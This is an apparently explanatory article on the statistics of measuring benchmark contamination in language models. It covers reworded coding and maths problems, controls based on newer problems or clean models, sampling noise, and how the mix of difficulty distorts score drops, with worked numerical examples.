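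Li, Su and Lyu counted only the losses for RepoReason's "memorization rate". A researcher who did the same with GPT-6 Luna would find that it lost 36% of its right answers without any rewriting. *Excess Separability* (2026), a paper on detecting contamination from a model's internal activity, warns of the same kind of error, regression to the mean. If testers use the same result both to choose problems and to score the model, the score looks inflated even without contamination.

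### What new wording does by itself

Akli and colleagues found that gains and losses on LiveCodeBench nearly cancel when averaged over ten models. With vaguer wording, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B gained 52 problems and lost 35, while DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B gained 32 and lost 47. By the formula above, neither net change is clearly different from zero. But someone who had tested only the DeepSeek model might have taken its net loss of 15 problems for a sign of contamination.

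Models also differ in which parts of a rewrite lower their scores. Akli and colleagues made the descriptions of HumanEval problems vaguer, then also made the names of the functions and their inputs vaguer. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 95.7% of the original problems, 96.3% with only the description changed and 89.0% with the names changed as well. StarCoder2-15B's score fell 11 points when the description changed and less than one point more when the names did. As with renamed repositories, the rewrites could have lowered scores by making memorized solutions harder to recall or by removing useful information. Testing both kinds of change on newer problems would help to distinguish these causes.

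In one LiveCodeBench problem, a traveller exchanges the currency of each country for that of the next. A model worked backwards from the last country and got 3 instead of 5. When the description used "resources" and "entities" instead of currencies and countries, the same model worked forwards and got the right answer. Akli and colleagues think the financial language suggested the wrong method.

They found 69 problems on which vaguer wording helped at least two models, and infer that some original descriptions are misleading. However, the ten models made 411 gains across 1,055 problems, and if those gains had fallen at random, nearly 60 problems would have had two or more. The currency explanation may be right, but the number of shared gains is not strong evidence for it.

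Wang and colleagues also found that some typing errors in variable names raised scores, and that for all five of their models the best wording of each problem did better than the original. But picking the best of several noisy results exaggerates the improvement. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving a problem however it is worded, and writes ten programs for each of ten wordings. The best wording will appear to have a success rate of about 74%. To find out whether it is better, a tester has to run that wording again.

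The opposite error is to search only for failures. In *Micro Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation*, Paul, Zhu and Bayley (2026) replaced words in the descriptions of 900 Java tasks with others of similar meaning. They tried the closest paraphrases first and stopped when a model's program behaved differently from the one it had written for the original description. On average, replacing two or three words was enough. The models were old and included Codex and Llama 2.

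This search always ends in a failure, so it can't show whether other paraphrases would have helped. The search took about 14 or 15 attempts per task, and a model that randomly wrote a different program once in 14 attempts would give much the same result. Some replacements also changed the task, as when "character" became "protagonist" in a task about replacing characters in a text.

In a fairer test of sensitivity to wording, researchers choose the set of rewordings in advance and report all the results. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) does this for factual questions, mathematics and calls to software tools. It uses a median of seven to ten wordings per question and gives every model the same ones. If a model's score on the variants lies within the range of its scores on such rewordings, the new wording is enough to explain the drop.

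### Losses on newly written questions

Scores can drop by a large amount even on questions that were not available to leak. Google's *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) uses new questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Its 544 questions are in groups of four, with each group built from one seed. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right every time across repeated tries and related questions. Across all 18 models, the share of groups that a model could get right, but not consistently, ranged from 7.6% to 80.1%.

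Stricter scoring could explain most of the drop in score for the best models. The strict score requires four right answers, and a model with an independent 97% chance of getting each one right will get all four right 89% of the time (0.97⁴). A study of rewritten code problems has the same flaw if it compares the share of seeds that a model solves in one attempt with the share for which it solves every variant. The second share will be lower even if the variants are as easy as the seeds and no seeds leaked into the training data.

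The size of the loss does not carry over to code. Kelly and colleagues kept a seed only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four tries, which favours questions that models answer inconsistently. In addition, nearly three quarters of the wrong answers came from questions about images.

### Subtracting the drop on newer problems

The main control compares two drops, both measured with the same rewrite:

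excess drop = (score on old seeds − score on their variants) − (score on newer problems − score on their variants)

If the rewrite lowers the model's score by 7 points on problems it cannot have seen, then the rewrite itself can explain about 7 points of the drop on the old seeds. Opoku and Banahene write this as Δ = τ + b, where Δ is the observed drop, τ is the part due to earlier exposure and b is the drop the rewrite would have caused without that exposure. They estimate b on problems they wrote and kept private, because nobody can observe it on problems that may have leaked.

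Suppose the model in the example solves 60 of 100 newer problems and 53 of their variants, with 14 losses and 7 gains. The drop is 7 points, with a 95% interval from about −2 to 16. The excess drop is 12 − 7 = 5 points. Its standard error combines those of the two drops:

√(4.5² + 4.5²) = 6.4 points

The 95% interval for the excess drop therefore runs from about −8 to 18 points, so the data are compatible with no effect of contamination and also with a large one. One drop is clearly above zero and the other isn't, but this doesn't show that the two drops differ.

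Detecting a modest effect takes many problems. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) uses the rule that a test will detect an effect of 2.8 standard errors 80% of the time. In the example, 2.8 standard errors is 18 points. Detecting an excess drop of 5 points would take about 1,300 problems in each set if losses and gains stayed as frequent as in the example. All 164 HumanEval problems and 164 newer ones would be enough only for an effect of about 14 points. The 110-task control for rewritten repositories was also too small to reliably detect a modest effect.

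Opoku and Banahene also had too few control problems to estimate the effect of exposure precisely. They audited 200 mathematics problems and 200 science questions but used only 60 and 40 private ones, respectively, as controls. The five models' drops ranged from −2.5 to 4.5 points, and none was clearly different from zero, but the intervals for the effect of exposure were more than 20 points wide. They recommend using at least as many control problems as audited ones.

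### What the control assumes

The subtraction is valid only if, without a leak, the rewrite would have lowered the model's score by the same amount on both sets. The two sets should therefore be equally difficult, come from the same kind of source and contain similar numbers of faulty variants. In the example, the model solves 80% of the old seeds and 60% of the newer problems. The newer ones may be harder, or a leak may have raised the score on the old ones.

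Problem difficulty should be measured with other models. Picking newer problems until the tested model's two scores match would build the effect of any leak into the control. *Excess Separability* suggests using the share of reference models that solve each problem, with models that are older than the benchmark or have training data known to be clean. Very old models may fail nearly every problem, however, in which case their results can't be used to tell which problems are harder.

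If some mismatch between the two sets is likely, testers can widen the interval to allow for it. For example, if the rewrite itself might lower scores by up to 3 points more or less on the old seeds than on the newer problems, the interval for the excess drop becomes about −11 to 21 points. How much to allow is a matter of judgement. In a simulation with a true mismatch of 5 points and 800 problems in each set, Opoku and Banahene's intervals contained the true value only 44.5% of the time when calculated without allowing for the mismatch.

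The newer problems must also be new to the model. Later rounds of training, or web access during the test, can expose a model to problems published after its stated cutoff. Even if the model has not seen the newer problems, the old seeds have had years to attract tutorials, discussions and imitations, so an excess drop may come from familiarity with that material rather than from a leak of the benchmark.

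Where no newer problems exist, testers can instead subtract the drop of a clean model, one that has not seen the benchmark. Xiao and Cheng's results show why some control is necessary. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending for a short text, clean models scored about 21 points lower on the paraphrased questions, which were harder for all the models. Deliberately contaminated models had a drop of the same size. After subtracting a clean model's drop, Xiao and Cheng measured an average effect of 18.7 points across the four benchmarks for models trained on the test questions, and −1.2 points for two models trained only on the official practice questions.

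It is hard to find capable models that are clean, meaning that their training ended before the benchmark appeared. Xiao and Cheng tried to group models this way, but for nine of 11 benchmarks, none of their 12 models was clean. In a larger set of 69, the few clean models were old and weak. The estimated effect of exposure on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was positive or negative depending on how they averaged the questions.

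### Points, percentages and the mix of difficulty

A rewrite that adds the same amount of difficulty for everyone still lowers some scores more than others. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, estimate difficulty with a formula from educational testing, in which the chance of success depends only on the gap between a model's ability and a problem's difficulty:

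chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

The table applies this formula to four invented models, assuming all the seeds are equally difficult and the rewrite raises their difficulty by 1.

| Score on seeds | Score on variants | Drop in points | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 87.5% | 7.5 | 8% |
| 80% | 59.5% | 20.5 | 26% |
| 50% | 26.9% | 23.1 | 46% |
| 5% | 1.9% | 3.1 | 62% |

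The model that started at 50% lost the most points, while the one that started at 5% lost the fewest points but the largest share of its score. None of these models has memorised anything, and all four faced the same change, so ranking models by the size of their drop, in points or in relative terms, partly ranks them by starting score. The same change also causes a smaller drop in points near 0% and 100%, which makes the control unreliable if the model solves almost all or almost none of one set.

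The choice of measure can reverse the result of the control. Suppose a model falls from 90% to 78% on the old seeds and from 50% to 42% on the newer problems. It loses more points on the old seeds (12 against 8), which suggests contamination, but a smaller share of its original score (13% against 16%), which suggests the opposite. By the formula above, these falls correspond to increases in difficulty of 0.93 on the old seeds and 0.32 on the newer problems, which agrees with the comparison in points.

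The same conversion applies to the model that started at 80% and 60%. Its fall from 60% to 53% on the newer problems corresponds to a fall from 80% to 75% on the old seeds. The control would then explain 5 of the 12 points instead of 7, leaving 7 unexplained instead of 5. With 100 problems in each set, a 7-point difference is still too small to distinguish from zero. A conclusion that depends on which of these calculations is used is not safe.

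A benchmark score is an average over easy and hard problems. If a rewrite changes the proportion of easy problems, two models' scores can drop by very different amounts even when neither model has seen any of the problems. In this invented example, 80% of the seeds but only 20% of the variants are easy.

| Model | Easy problems solved | Hard problems solved | Score on seeds | Score on variants | Drop in points |
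|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 40% | 84% | 51% | 33 |
| B | 85% | 60% | 80% | 65% | 15 |

Model A's ability on easy and hard problems hasn't changed, but it looks contaminated because it leads the other model on the seeds, falls behind it on the variants and drops more than twice as far. Comparing the two models on easy and hard problems separately would show that Model A's ability is unchanged.

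Sun and colleagues measured how far the problems in 25 benchmarks are from being evenly spread across a difficulty scale from 0 to 1. HumanEval's problems would have to move by an average of 0.148 to be evenly spread, and MBPP+'s by 0.163. Scores on these benchmarks therefore give some levels of difficulty much more weight than others, though this isn't necessarily a flaw, because an even spread is only a neutral reference. HumanEval also has no problems in one stretch of about a sixth of the scale. Variants that fall into this gap could reveal differences between models that the original problems could not.

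They also prove a limit on how much a benchmark's mix of difficulties can distort a comparison between two models. If the gap between the models' scores changes by at most L per unit of difficulty, the gap on the benchmark differs from the gap on the desired mix by at most L times the distance between the mixes. With L = 0.5, the gap on HumanEval could differ from the gap on an even mix by up to 0.5 × 0.148, or 7.4 points. A model that leads by more than that on HumanEval would also lead on an even mix.

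### When a leak causes little or no drop

As the planted MBPP+ leak showed, a contaminated model can do almost as well on reworded problems as on the originals. To measure how much of a leak's effect is missed by comparing the two, Opoku and Banahene trained four models on the published wording of 100 mathematics problems, four times each. Relative to problems they had not leaked, accuracy rose by 25 points on the published wording and by 19 points on paraphrases the models had never seen. Comparing originals with paraphrases would therefore reveal only 6 of the 25 points.

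They estimate that such a comparison misses 76% of a leak's effect, with an interval from 50% to 113%. The excess drop has the same problem, because it subtracts the score on the variants, which the leak has also raised. For the model in the example, an excess drop of 5 points after rewording alone could therefore reflect a leak effect of about 20 points, or no effect at all.

Their rule for declaring an advantage was also conservative, flagging a planted advantage of 10 points in only 5% to 11% of simulated audits. Anyone who claims that a model is clean should therefore report the largest effect that the test could have missed.
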